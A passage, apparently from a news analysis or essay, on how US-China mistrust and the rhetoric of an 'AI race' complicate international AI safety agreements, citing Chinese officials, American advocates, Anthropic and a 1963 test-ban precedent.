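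Mistrust makes any of these agreements harder to reach. American officials have argued that authoritarian governments would ignore a global limit on AI, while China opposes any arrangement that might hold back its progress. The two sides describe each other's policies in similar terms. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, accused "a certain developed country" of seeking "technological hegemony" and building "exclusive small clubs". The computer scientist Gao Wen wrote in *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, that AI was a "strategic commanding height" in competition between major powers.

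American safety advocates may add to this mistrust by using the language of rivalry. Dorsey wants rules so that the country can "truly win the AI race". Anthropic told the White House in 2025 that it supported the effort to "maintain and strengthen America's dominance". Such language can win over legislators who would ignore an appeal to safety alone. But if Chinese officials read that American safety rules are a way to dominate, they have a reason to see a proposed treaty as part of the same plan. Arbel and Tokson add that talk of a race can cause one, because each country treats the other's response as proof that it was right to worry.

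Nobody has measured this effect, but it seems to have limits, since the Soviet Union joined the 1963 nuclear test ban despite President Kennedy's public promise to keep testing underground.
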